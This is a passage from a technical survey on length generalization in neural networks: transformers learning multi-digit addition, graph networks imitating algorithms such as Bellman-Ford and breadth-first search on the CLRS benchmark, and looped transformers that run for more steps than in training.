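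Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, combined both changes with a better position encoding, which tells a transformer where each token is. Their encoding, FIRE, adjusts the attention score between two tokens according to their distance divided by the length of the text so far. This ratio stays between 0 and 1, so longer texts produce no values outside the range seen in training. During training they also assigned positions at random from a larger range, keeping the tokens in order. After training on sums of up to 40 digits, the best of ten models with 25 million parameters solved over 98% of 100-digit sums.

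Longer training sums helped more than proportionally:

| Longest sums in training | Longest sums the model could add | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 |

An accuracy of 98% on 100-digit numbers implies an error rate of about 0.02% per column. If that rate stayed constant, accuracy would fall to 50% at about 3,400 columns. But the format has only 102 different hints, so the model runs out of them long before that.

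More than 90% of the errors affected a single digit, which is consistent with only one column in ten passing a wrong carry on. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry, so Zhou, Alon and colleagues conclude that carries are not the main obstacle. However, they tested 1,000 random sums per length, which provide little evidence about long carries.

Most of the evidence suggests that the models misread digit positions. When models without hints, trained on numbers of up to 10 digits, got 11-digit sums wrong, they had often added digits next to the correct ones. When the two digits of each column were written next to each other, the models instead put results in places next to the correct ones in the answer. With position encodings other than FIRE, models often stopped too early. Model size made little difference. A model with 5 million parameters solved about 80% of 100-digit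 sums, more than one with 268 million.

*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses Abacus embeddings to give the model each digit's column number. Each digit gets a learned vector for its place within its own number, so all units digits share one vector and all tens digits share another. During training, the column numbering starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so a 20-digit sum can also train the vectors for places up to about 120. In tests, the numbering starts at 1.

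Trained on numbers of at most 20 digits, these models solved up to 99% of 100-digit sums and could handle up to 120 digits, six times the training length. This limit comes from the random starting value, and a wider range of starting values would raise it. Feeding the input into each layer again and looping the layers raised average accuracy on longer sums from 92.9% to 99.1%.

Abacus embeddings encode which column each digit belongs to, which is half of the state the network needs for addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) points out that such embeddings contain no procedure for the carry, so the model still has to learn one. The paper also warns that better accuracy on longer sums is not the same as learning the addition rule.

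Sorting shows the same division between finding the data and processing them. *Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) trained a transformer to sort lists of up to eight numbers by repeatedly picking the smallest one left. On longer lists, its attention became less focused and it often picked the same number again. With a learned mask that hides numbers already sorted, the network sorted lists of 100 without error.

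*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) combined shared column positions with a scratchpad, and its models solved some sums of 30 numbers with 30 digits each. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) used scratchpads in which each new state follows from the previous one. Depending on the random seed, one format extended addition from 10 digits in training to 18–20, and another from 4 digits to 26–30.

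### Which rules transformers tend to learn

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed a general explanation of why some formats work. They defined RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move one place forward or back, but it cannot do other arithmetic with positions. It also has no loops or branches.

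"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" conjectures that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program describes the solution, and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Ordinary addition has no known short program, because the program would have to find the middle of the input and count from there. With index hints, reversed addition has a short program, but addition in the usual order needs a much longer one. Consistent with this, models given hints in the usual order could add longer random numbers in experiments but failed when the carries were longer than any in training.

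The condition about variety explains this failure. Carries in random sums are so short that a program that looks back only a few columns gets nearly all the sums right. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues therefore made carries of every length equally common in training. Their models could then add longer numbers in the usual order too, even with the longest possible carries. The Neural GPU, by contrast, had handled carries only up to about the longest in its training.

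Zhou, Bradley and colleagues use RASP-L to predict behaviour and do not claim that the weights of a trained transformer contain the program. Failing to find a short program for a task is also weak evidence that none exists. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), for instance, gives a program for addition that works if RASP-L operations can repeat.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes a related language, C-RASP, as the most predictive theory now available, because researchers can prove whether a task has a C-RASP program. But knowing that a program exists is not enough to determine how long the training examples must be. For C-RASP in general, no algorithm can compute a length that is guaranteed to suffice, and for a restricted version the guaranteed length is exponential. Transformers often generalize after training on much shorter examples.

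### Same training data, different results

Even a good format does not ensure that a model can add longer numbers. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models on the same examples in the same order and varied only the starting weights. All ten had almost no training error and added numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly, but their accuracy on longer numbers differed widely. When the order of the training data also varied, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90, according to McLeish and colleagues' summary. Accuracy on longer numbers also rose and fell during training, while accuracy on shorter ones stayed perfect.

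The training data therefore do not determine which rule a model learns. Many rules give the same answers up to 40 digits and different ones after that, and the one a model learns depends on chance. Two models can score the same on short sums even though only one has learned addition. The best of ten runs shows that a transformer can learn a rule that works at 100 digits, but identifying such a model requires testing it on long sums with known answers.

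*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) tests whether models that fail on longer numbers have learned the rule for addition but accumulate errors when applying it. Six architectures learned to add numbers of up to 8 digits with perfect accuracy on each digit. On longer numbers, their accuracy fell even with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier digits at each step. Mistakes in earlier digits therefore cannot explain the drop, so the models had learned something that works only at familiar lengths.

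Training on related tasks can help models add longer numbers. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained models on reversed addition up to 16 digits and on two simpler tasks up to 32 digits, which were adding without carries and outputting only the carries. Some models could then add numbers of 17 to 32 digits and others could not, though they differed only in their starting weights. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits. The models had apparently learned to handle longer positions from the simpler tasks, but only up to the length those tasks covered.

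Training on unrelated tasks alongside addition may not help models add longer numbers. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), small transformers trained on several integer tasks at once scored zero on sums of 7 to 10 digits for every mixture that included addition. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers also struggle with longer binary sums without index hints.

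### Learning from its own answers

A model that can add 16-digit numbers can often add 17-digit numbers too. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used this small margin to extend the range one digit at a time. For reversed addition, the procedure was:

1. Train a transformer with 14 million parameters on 2 million correct sums of 1 to 16 digits.
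2. Have it solve 50,000 random 17-digit sums, and treat its answers as correct.
3. Train it for another 1,500 steps on the old and new sums, drawing half of the examples from the newest set.
4. Repeat with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

The model reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits without index hints or any position encoding. Its training data included no correct answers to sums of more than 16 digits except those it produced itself.

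Errors can also compound across the rounds of training. Each round turns the model's wrong answers into training examples, which make the next model worse, and that model produces more wrong answers. If the share of wrong answers grew by a fifth per round, 0.1% would become 3.8% after 20 rounds. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues call this compounding an error avalanche. They often found that a model's answers at the next length were less accurate than the answers it had just trained on.

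With digits in the usual order, the model's errors compounded quickly. It started with correct sums of up to 10 digits, got worse after a few rounds and then collapsed. Many of its wrong answers were too short, so Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues discarded any answer more than two digits shorter than the longest in its batch. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers. With this filter, the model still solved more than 98% of sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

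A length filter cannot catch a wrong digit in an answer of the right length. For harder tasks, several models were trained from different seeds, and only the answers on which most of them agreed were kept. In multiplication, requiring at least four of five models to agree raised the share of correct answers from 31% to 93.3%. Voting reduces variance but not bias, so if all the models stop too early, they may agree on the same wrong answer. The length filter protects better against that error.

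Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how many wrong answers the process can tolerate by adding errors to the training answers for reversed addition. Enough errors made the next round fail, but the model tolerated more of them after 20 rounds than after 5. Missing digits and digits that were off by one did more harm than completely random answers, presumably because a model can learn a consistent mistake as if it were part of the rule. The model also made these mistakes by itself. Most of its wrong digits were off by exactly one, as they would be after a missed carry.

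When the model had trained on its own wrong answers to certain 19-digit sums, its accuracy on those sums fell further in later rounds. It could still learn to add longer numbers if wrong answers remained rare in its training data.

Since the only outside information came from short sums, the first model must already have learned much of the rule. With more rounds, the model could also add numbers that exceeded its latest training length by a wider margin, and larger pretrained models extended their range faster. The evidence is weakest for long carries, especially in the usual digit order. Among 50,000 random 70-digit sums, only one or two contain a carry that crosses six columns, so neither the training data nor a random test would reveal much about long carries.

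### Tens of millions of steps

The longest runs come from networks that are much closer to a conventional machine. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trained small controllers to imitate each elementary step of an addition procedure, using 25 to 75 step-by-step records of binary sums with at most 3 digits. Some of the controllers then correctly added two 5,000-digit numbers, which took 50,070,010 steps. If errors occurred independently, a flawless run of that length would be unlikely with an error rate above about 6 in 100 million per step.

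Every digit of the numbers in this test was a one, so every column produces its own carry and none merely passes a carry on. The test shows that the controller can keep going for a very long time, but it does not cover columns that only pass a carry on. Success also depended on the training schedule, and more training did not always help. *Differentiable Exact Learning* constructs incorrect controllers that reproduce the short expert records, so a perfect fit to short examples does not guarantee the right rule here either.

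## Running graph algorithms

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Column addition passes a single carry from one step to the next, but a graph algorithm keeps a value for every node and may update all of them in each round. In neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers train networks to imitate classical algorithms like these, usually by training them on the algorithms' intermediate states as well as their answers.

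Most of these networks are graph neural networks, which store a list of numbers for each node. At every step, a node receives a message from each neighbour, combines the messages (for example, by taking the largest number in each position) and updates its own list. All nodes and steps share the same weights, so a network trained on graphs of 16 nodes can also run on graphs of 1,600, for as many steps as the algorithm needs.

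### Shortest routes between four towns

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest route from one node to every other. At the start, the first node has distance 0 and all others have distance infinity. In each round, every node v keeps the smallest of its current distance and the distances it would have through its neighbours:

dist(v) ← min(dist(v), dist(u) + length(u, v))

Here u runs over all nodes with an edge to v. Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B (length 1), A to C (4), B to C (2), B to D (4.05) and C to D (2).

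| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3, through B | 5.05, through B |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3, through B | 5.00, through C |

In round 2, D's distance through C would be 6, based on C's round 1 distance of 4, so D takes the route through B. By round 3, C's distance has dropped to 3 and the route through C is shorter. Three rounds are enough for four nodes because a shortest route never visits a node twice.

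Suppose a network adds a new error of at most d to every distance in each round. Adding a road length leaves an old error unchanged. Taking the minimum does not enlarge it either, because if every candidate is off by at most E, the smallest computed candidate is within E of the true minimum. So L is 1 in the simple error model from the start, and after n rounds every distance is off by at most nd.

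Small errors can change which route is chosen while barely changing the distance. D's two routes differ by 0.05, and their errors may have opposite signs, so the right choice is certain only while 2 × n × d is below 0.05. If d is 0.001, this is true for 24 rounds. The four towns need only three rounds, but in a large graph two such routes might not meet until round 30, when the wrong one could be chosen.

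Random errors also cancel less here than in a running total, because taking the minimum tends to select estimates that are too low. If two routes are equally long and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the minimum is too low by 0.56 standard deviations on average, and these shortfalls add up over many rounds.

All this assumes that d stays the same on larger graphs, but it may change because distances there may be longer than any in training. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, found that errors could grow faster than the number of steps in language models fine-tuned on Bellman-Ford.

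### Neural Execution Engines

One way to prevent such errors is to learn an algorithm's parts separately and make the data passed between them exact. Yan and colleagues did this in their Neural Execution Engines, which sorted lists of 100 numbers using a learned mask. An ordinary transformer trained on the same short lists scored below 10% on lists of 100.

Besides having unfocused attention, the transformer confused numbers that were close in value, such as 53 and 54, even on short lists. Giving it the numbers in binary, with a learned vector for each bit, raised its accuracy on lists of eight from 93.1% to 96.7%, and further changes to the architecture brought it to 99%. Without the mask, accuracy on longer lists still dropped steeply.

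At each step, the network outputs the smallest remaining number and a pointer to its place in the list. A small second network then uses the pointer to update the mask, which serves as the algorithm's state by recording exactly which numbers are left. The main network no longer has to work this out from a half-sorted list, so its attention can stay sharp.

The same minimum-finding part also worked, without retraining, in Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes by processing nodes in order of distance. Yan and colleagues combined it with a network that had learned addition. They trained on graphs of up to 8 nodes and tested on 100 graphs of each size up to 100 nodes. Accuracy was 100% at all but two sizes, and at least 99.98% at the other two.

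Every distance was an 8-bit whole number, so a sum was either right or wrong and could not drift. The addition network could add numbers it had never seen, with 100% accuracy after training on 89 of the 256 possible values and 96.5% after training on 64. But Yan and colleagues split the algorithm into parts and set the order in which the parts run, so these results are evidence of reliable execution more than of discovering an algorithm.

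### The CLRS benchmark

Early work in this field was hard to compare because each group generated its own data. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) set a common test of 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, known as CLRS after its authors' initials. They include Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra as well as methods for sorting, searching, matching strings and finding the outline of a set of points. The benchmark presents every input as a graph, so a list to be sorted becomes a graph with one node per element.

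Each training example includes the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints in the benchmark. In insertion sort, which inserts one element after another into a sorted list, the hints give the current order, the element being inserted and the place where it belongs. A network trains on 1,000 runs with 16 nodes and is tested on runs with 64.

The benchmark leaves out tasks with numerical answers. For shortest routes, it scores each node's predecessor on the route and ignores the length. In the four-town example, a network that sent D through B would be marked wrong on D, even though its route would be only 1% too long.

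On new inputs with 16 nodes, a standard message-passing network scored over 90% on nearly all tasks. With 64 nodes, it averaged 45%, and the best of the five networks that Veličković and colleagues tested averaged 50.84%. Another network, Triplet-GMPNN, raised the average to 80.04% in the same year. The highest average reported in *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) is 96.64%.

FloydNet stores a state for each pair of nodes instead of each node. To update the pair (i, k), it combines the states of (i, j) and (j, k) for every possible intermediate node j, much as the Floyd-Warshall algorithm does when it finds the shortest paths between all pairs. Part of the gain probably comes from this close match between network and task. FloydNet's computing time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Yu and colleagues also found that removing the hints improved results on most tasks, and that models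 trained without them did better on inputs of up to 256 nodes.

### Why intermediate states can hurt

Showing a network every step of an algorithm can make it perform worse, and one reason is the mismatch between training and rollout. In the original CLRS set-up, half of the time training replaced the network's predicted state with the correct state, a technique called teacher forcing. During testing, the network had only its own predictions. Triplet-GMPNN's training was stable enough to do without teacher forcing, and its performance improved.

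Another reason is that these networks pass each step not only the predicted state but also the internal lists of numbers from the step before. Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, argue that a classical algorithm doesn't need this history, because its current state determines the next one. At best the extra numbers are redundant, and on larger inputs they may mislead the network.

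Bohde and colleagues removed the history and called the result ForgetNet. It did better than the original network on 23 of the 30 tasks. The score rose by 67 percentage points on depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backing up, and by 25 points on insertion sort.

Performance on some tasks, including Floyd-Warshall, got worse without the history. Early in training the predicted states are poor, and without the history the later steps have nothing else to work from. Training losses were indeed highest at the later steps. Bohde and colleagues therefore added a gate that lets some history through and a penalty that pushes the gate to close as training goes on. This version averaged 82.89% across the benchmark.

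*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) instead trained a network without hints. The network still fed an intermediate output back to itself at every step, but training did not constrain what that output contained. It beat the standard hint-trained network on 14 of 18 tasks. Four of those 14 are sorting algorithms, which become the same task without hints, so counting them once gives a fairer result of 11 of 15. Bellman-Ford was one of the exceptions, at 95.3% without hints and 96.7% with them.

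In sorting, the network without hints scored 91%, while the hint-trained network scored 75% on insertion sort and 32% on heapsort. A network that imitates insertion sort has to get a long series of dependent steps right. The network without hints settled nearly all of its output within the first few steps, so errors had far fewer steps in which to compound. Adding a training term that rewarded it for treating two lists with the same ordering alike raised its score to 98.7%.

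A high score of this kind is weak evidence that a network runs the algorithm it was meant to learn, and training with hints does not guarantee that it does. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) examined the standard hint-trained network for insertion sort. The network fitted its hints poorly, and in many cases the sorted list could be read from its internal state before the algorithm would have finished.

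### Forcing the states to be discrete

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, kept the hints but made the network round the state of each node and edge to one of a small fixed set of states before passing it to the next step. The network uses hard attention, so each node receives exactly one message, however many neighbours it has.

Rounding distances in this way would erase the difference between 5.00 and 5.05, so the network keeps them out of its states. It learns which candidate to select and when to keep a number, increase it by one or pass it along an edge to be added. Ordinary arithmetic then computes the new numbers. In the four-town example, a new error d could come only from the computer's rounding.

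They trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 1,600, using SALSA-CLRS, a successor to the CLRS benchmark designed for larger graphs. Here are the results for shortest paths, next to those of a pointer graph network, which had the highest average score in the original CLRS paper.

| Nodes in graph | Pointer graph network, nodes right | Pointer graph network, whole graphs right | Discrete network, whole graphs right |
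|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 100% |
| 80 | 94.2% | 3.3% | 100% |
| 160 | 92.0% | 0% | 100% |
| 800 | 87.1% | 0% | 100% |
| 1,600 | 84.5% | 0% | 100% |

The usual CLRS scores measure accuracy per node, which can be much higher than the share of graphs solved. In the table, a network that scores 94% on 80-node graphs solves 3% of them. The discrete network was also perfect on the other five tasks. Without the rounding, it did no better than the ordinary networks.

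Training used teacher forcing throughout. This did no harm here because a rounded state, when correct, is identical to the state used in training, so a rollout without mistakes gives the network only the kind of inputs it was trained on.

Discrete states also make it possible to prove that a trained network executes an algorithm correctly on graphs of any size, which test runs alone cannot do. Each new state depends only on the old state and one message, and there are finitely many of both. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could therefore check that the network handles every combination as the algorithm would. They also checked the rule by which attention picks its message, which completes the proof.

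The guarantee depends on hints, which supply the states, and on the researchers' choice of operations on numbers. Some CLRS algorithms need operations that this network cannot perform in a single step, such as averaging over all neighbours. Without hints, the method failed even on breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from a starting node one edge at a time. A network with k possible states tended to use them to number the first k layers around the start, and it failed beyond that distance.

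### Sudden failure after a perfect start

Breadth-first search also produced one of the clearest recent cases of a network that fits every training state and still fails later. The search's state is one bit per node, recording whether the node has been reached, and a node should switch to "reached" one step after its first neighbour does. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained a recurrent graph network on 6,000 graphs of up to 16 nodes, with 23 random seeds, and tested it on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes made of long chains of tightly connected groups.

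Seventeen of the networks made no errors. The other six reproduced every hint of every training graph, but on the long chains they began to mark nodes as reached before the search had reached them. One made no errors until step 16, when it marked some nodes too early, and by step 17 it had marked all of them. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood.

These results don't fit a constant error rate per step, because error built up in the internal lists that the network carried alongside the reached set. Resetting these lists to zero every four steps, while keeping the reached set, made five of the six networks perfect on the long chains. The sixth flooded too early for the resets to help.

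The failure was caused by giving the networks each node's number of neighbours, which breadth-first search does not need. Nodes in the long chains had about 15 neighbours, more than almost any node in training, and this pushed the internal lists a little further towards "reached" at every step. Raising this input by hand made the flood start earlier. In one network, it started after 48 steps at a value of 1.6, after 16 steps at 1.9 and after 2 steps at 3.0. Fixing the input at a typical value removed the failure in all six networks. Mazes up to 403 steps deep, where nodes have few neighbours, caused no failures.

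The original training data could not have prevented this failure, because training on it did not penalize a network for marking every node as reached from step 16 onwards. In that data, 99% of the graphs were at most five steps deep, and only 156 of 61,200 nodes were still unreached after step five. Adding just 200 densely connected graphs to the training set removed the failure in every run.

A network without the internal lists, close in design to ForgetNet, was also perfect on the long chains, which supports Bohde and colleagues' argument against using history. The remedies do not cover every network, though. Among the benchmark's own well-trained networks, 4 of 25 flooded without any such input, starting at nearly the same step on sparse and dense graphs. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not establish why. Most of the benchmark's tests are too shallow to reveal this late flooding because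 the search ends before it can begin.

### Transformers that search a graph

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it takes one step per layer, it cannot get through a deep graph in a single pass. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) studied what it learns instead. The model receives a list of one-way edges, a start and a goal, and has to name the next node on a path between them. This is the first move in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, which is hard because no earlier moves reveal the answer.

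Performance depended heavily on the training graphs. In simple random graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look even five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs in which every distance was equally common and simple heuristics did not work. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes.

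To find out how the trained models worked, researchers changed individual attention weights and inputs and traced which ones affected the answer. They found that each node's token holds a set of nodes reachable from that node. In every layer, a token copies the set of a node at the edge of its own set and merges the two. For example, if node 1's set contains node 3 and node 3's set contains node 5, the merge adds node 5 to node 1's set. A set's range can double with each layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 steps. The researchers identified this procedure for almost all inputs in the trained models, but not in an untrained one.

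The trained models often merged smaller sets than the procedure allowed, because training never required larger ones. A model trained to look at most 12 steps ahead managed 13 and 14 steps but no more. Its method was sound but limited in range, and executing the same merges more accurately would not have extended that range.

Larger graphs were harder to learn. With eight layers and a fixed amount of training, the share of random seeds that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Adding parameters did not consistently help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached a mediocre solution sooner, but the amount of training they needed to get past it showed no relation to their size.

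When the model could search step by step, it no longer needed many layers, and three were enough to learn depth-first search at every graph size tested. The task still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger models learned it from fewer examples but used more computation overall. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, but their models were very small, and they allow that much larger ones might behave differently.

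Training on graphs that are too deep for the model may cause part of the difficulty. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the simpler question of whether two nodes are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can answer it when connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart, or 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. Training graphs within this limit push the model towards the correct algorithm, while deeper ones push it towards a rule of thumb based on how many neighbours each node has. When they removed the deeper graphs from training, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too. For arithmetic addition, by contrast, longer training examples had helped.

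Performance also depends on the shape of the graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that transformers reached nearly perfect accuracy on grids but did not generalize on graphs made of separate chains. The paper's explanation is that a grid fits into a few dimensions, so a model can judge from two nodes' positions whether a path joins them. If that is right, the models that succeeded on grids may have been comparing positions rather than searching for a path.

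## Looped transformers run for more steps than in training

An ordinary transformer that takes one step per layer runs out of layers on a deep graph. A looped transformer avoids this limit by applying one block of layers to all the tokens, applying the same block to the result, and so on:

h(t+1) = B(h(t), input)

Here h(t) holds the activations after t passes, with one list of numbers per token, and B is the block, which usually has one to four layers. The user chooses the number of passes. Twenty passes through a three-layer block amount to 60 layers of computation but use the parameters of only three layers.

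Reusing the same weights at every step suits iterative algorithms because they apply the same rule at every step. In an ordinary transformer, a rule stored in layer 3 is missing from layer 7 unless training puts it there too. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the phrase "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". A model first has to look up the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. If the fact about the spouse is stored only in the early layers, the model has already passed those layers by the time it finds Lennon and can't use the fact.

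One experiment used 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities. Most of the facts appeared in two-step questions during training, but 5% appeared only on their own. An eight-layer transformer never learned to answer two-step questions about that 5%, however long it trained. It found the intermediate entity only from about the seventh layer on, which left too few layers for the second lookup. A four-layer block applied twice does the same amount of computation, but it learned to answer these questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data. When applied four times, the block needed about 2,000 passes.

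### A loop that settles can lose the question

Contraction shrinks old errors, but it can also erase the input if the looped block receives it only at the start. If each pass shrinks the difference between any two states by a tenth, 0.003% of the difference is left after 100 passes, so two different inputs end in practically the same state and get the same answer.

Feeding the input in again at every pass removes this conflict. Take a state that is a single number and the update

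h(t+1) = 0.9 × h(t) + 0.1 × x

where x is the input. The state settles at x wherever it starts. If x is 5 and an error pushes the state to 5.4, twenty passes bring it back to 5.05. The error fades while the input stays.

The input contains only the question, but a running algorithm must also keep intermediate results. This is no problem for algorithms that stop changing once they reach the answer, such as Bellman-Ford, where further rounds leave correct distances unchanged. Other algorithms must keep updating their state until they finish. A network that computes the parity of a string (whether it has an odd number of ones) by reading one bit per pass needs a different state after seven bits than after eight. If its state stops changing too early, it doesn't finish the computation, and if it runs for too many passes, it may corrupt an answer it had already reached.

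Schwarzschild, Bansal and colleagues encountered this second failure in 2021 and 2022 with recurrent convolutional networks, which repeatedly update each cell of a grid or string from its neighbours. They trained the networks on small mazes and on short prefix sums, where each output bit is the parity of the input up to that point. More passes at test time let the networks solve larger problems, but accuracy could then decline as the passes continued, which they called overthinking. One remedy, recall, was to feed the input in at every pass. The other, progressive training, starts from a state the network has reached after a random number of passes and trains it to get closer to the solution from there, so the network can't rely on a particular pass number.

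*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) explains why recall matters so much by analyzing fixed points, the states that the block leaves unchanged. Without recall, the loop's fixed points are isolated from one another for almost every setting of the weights, so the input can only determine which of these preset states the loop ends up in. Even that choice is hard to train, because when the loop converges, the effect of a small change in the input on the final state shrinks exponentially with the number of passes. With recall, the fixed point can shift with the input.

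Labovich proves that combining recall with outer normalization, which rescales the state after each pass, reliably allows fixed points that attract nearby states, respond smoothly to the input and can be trained. Recall alone does not guarantee a stable loop. In experiments with single-layer looped transformers on chess, sudoku and prefix sums, accuracy matched these predictions. Loops without recall did worst on prefix sums, scoring 0% on 512-bit strings in every configuration after training on 32-bit strings. They did better on chess and sudoku, where the board size stays the same.

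Isolated fixed points can be useful, since storing a bit requires exactly two of them. Labovich explains the prefix-sum results by arguing that the set of fixed points depends on the size of the state, so a choice learned at 32 bits largely fails to transfer to 512. The theory also counts a loop as successful only if it settles on the right answer. This excludes loops that have to stop at the right moment, although some of them work well.

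### One pass for each bit

*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* made the number of passes depend on the length of the problem. Its tasks included parity, copying a string, adding binary numbers, counting the ones in a string and listing its distinct symbols. Zhou and colleagues had found that ordinary transformers generalize poorly to longer inputs on parity, addition and copying with repeated symbols.

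To compute parity, a looped transformer can process one bit per pass, shifting the string by one place and flipping the answer if the arriving bit is a 1. The network was not trained on these steps, only on the final answer, which had to be correct after six passes for a six-bit string and after seven for a seven-bit string. Because the same block had to work for all the training lengths, processing one bit per pass was a natural solution. The network also received the input again at every pass.

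Training used strings of fewer than 20 symbols. When given the correct number of passes at test time, the parity model remained nearly perfect beyond 40 bits. Addition and copying were still almost perfect at ten symbols beyond the training length, where ordinary transformers 20 times as deep as the looped block failed. Without the repeated input, the looped models generally did worse on long problems, most visibly in addition, counting and listing distinct symbols.

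Supplying the number of passes helps the network substantially, because it specifies how many steps the algorithm takes. The alternative was to run the loop for longer and use the output from the pass at which the model was most confident. This worked almost as well for addition, copying and listing distinct symbols, because these models had learned to hold their answer for a while after finding it, although training did not require this. The models for parity and counting did not hold their answers. For these tasks, choosing the stopping point by average confidence over many strings of the same length was more reliable than choosing it separately for each string.

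### Longer chains of lookups

Kohli and colleagues did not tell their models how many passes a question needs. They extended the two-step questions to chains, in which the model receives a starting entity and a list of relations and must name the final entity. Each lookup is called a hop. The graph had 200 entities and ten relations, and the models had to store its facts in their weights. The block had four layers and received the input only once. Some models trained with a fixed number of passes, and others with a random number between two and eight.

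Training began with one and two hops and added another hop whenever accuracy reached 95%. The model with a random number of passes needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master four hops. It then reached 19 hops with relatively few more, which suggests the hard part was finding the rule.

To compare training schemes fairly, Kohli and colleagues trained all models on chains of up to 12 hops and tested them on chains of up to 24. The models struggled on longer chains when they ran for no more passes than in training. When they ran for more, a model trained with six passes reached 14 hops, while models trained with eight passes or a random number of passes reached 19.

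More passes eventually stopped helping. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the score of the correct entity exceeded that of its strongest competitor. This lead grew over the first passes, peaked and then shrank, for both short and long chains. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline was enough to make the answer wrong. Training with a random number of passes slowed the decline. Feeding in the input again did not stop it, although it did in the maze networks, possibly because the input here contains only the starting entity and the relations and so cannot restore an intermediate entity that the loop has lost.

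Stopping the loop in time avoids some of the damage. An earlier rule stopped it when its output hardly changed between passes, but in this setting the rule often stopped the loop too soon, while its prediction was still uncertain. Kohli and colleagues therefore also required a confident prediction. The combined rule helps only if the loop reaches the right answer at some point.

Larger blocks of six or eight layers did not consistently extend the range beyond training. Starting weights mattered a good deal. The models described so far began with a block that passes its input through unchanged. Of five runs of the same model with ordinary random starting weights, one gained nothing from extra passes, one gained and stayed stable, and three gained to varying degrees but got worse as the loop continued.

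### Two ways to carry the state

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined how such loops work inside and where they break down. They used three tasks, all of which apply a list of operations to a starting state:

- In knowledge-graph traversal, the state is an entity and each operation is a relation that leads to another entity. Every relation is a permutation, so no two entities lead to the same one.
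- In polynomial iteration, the state is a whole number below M. Each step multiplies it by a given number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by M.
- In finite-state composition, each operation is a function given by an arbitrary table that assigns a next state to every state. Some of these functions are permutations, and others send several states to the same one.

Liang and colleagues compared two designs, both with three layers, two attention heads per layer and no position encoding. They trained both on at most 11 operations and only on the final answer. The matched loop, which follows *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, receives the input at every pass, runs one pass per input token and gives its answer at a final equals sign. The decoupled loop, which follows Kohli and colleagues, receives the input once and trains with a random number of passes. The designs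 also differ in normalization and other details, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any single difference.

On the knowledge graph, the matched-loop model keeps the current entity at the equals sign. At each pass, it attends from the equals sign to the next relation and replaces the entity with the one the relation leads to. To confirm this, Liang and colleagues replaced the activations at the equals sign with those from another question. At hop 14 of questions with 19 relations, the model applied the original question's next relation to the other question's entity in 95.2% of cases.

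As in column addition, the model also needs its current position. The activations of each relation token change after the model has used it, and this change takes the place of a counter. Liang and colleagues call a relation live at the pass that uses it and consumed two passes later. They averaged the difference between live and consumed activations over hops 5 to 11, which gave one direction for each of four places in the block.

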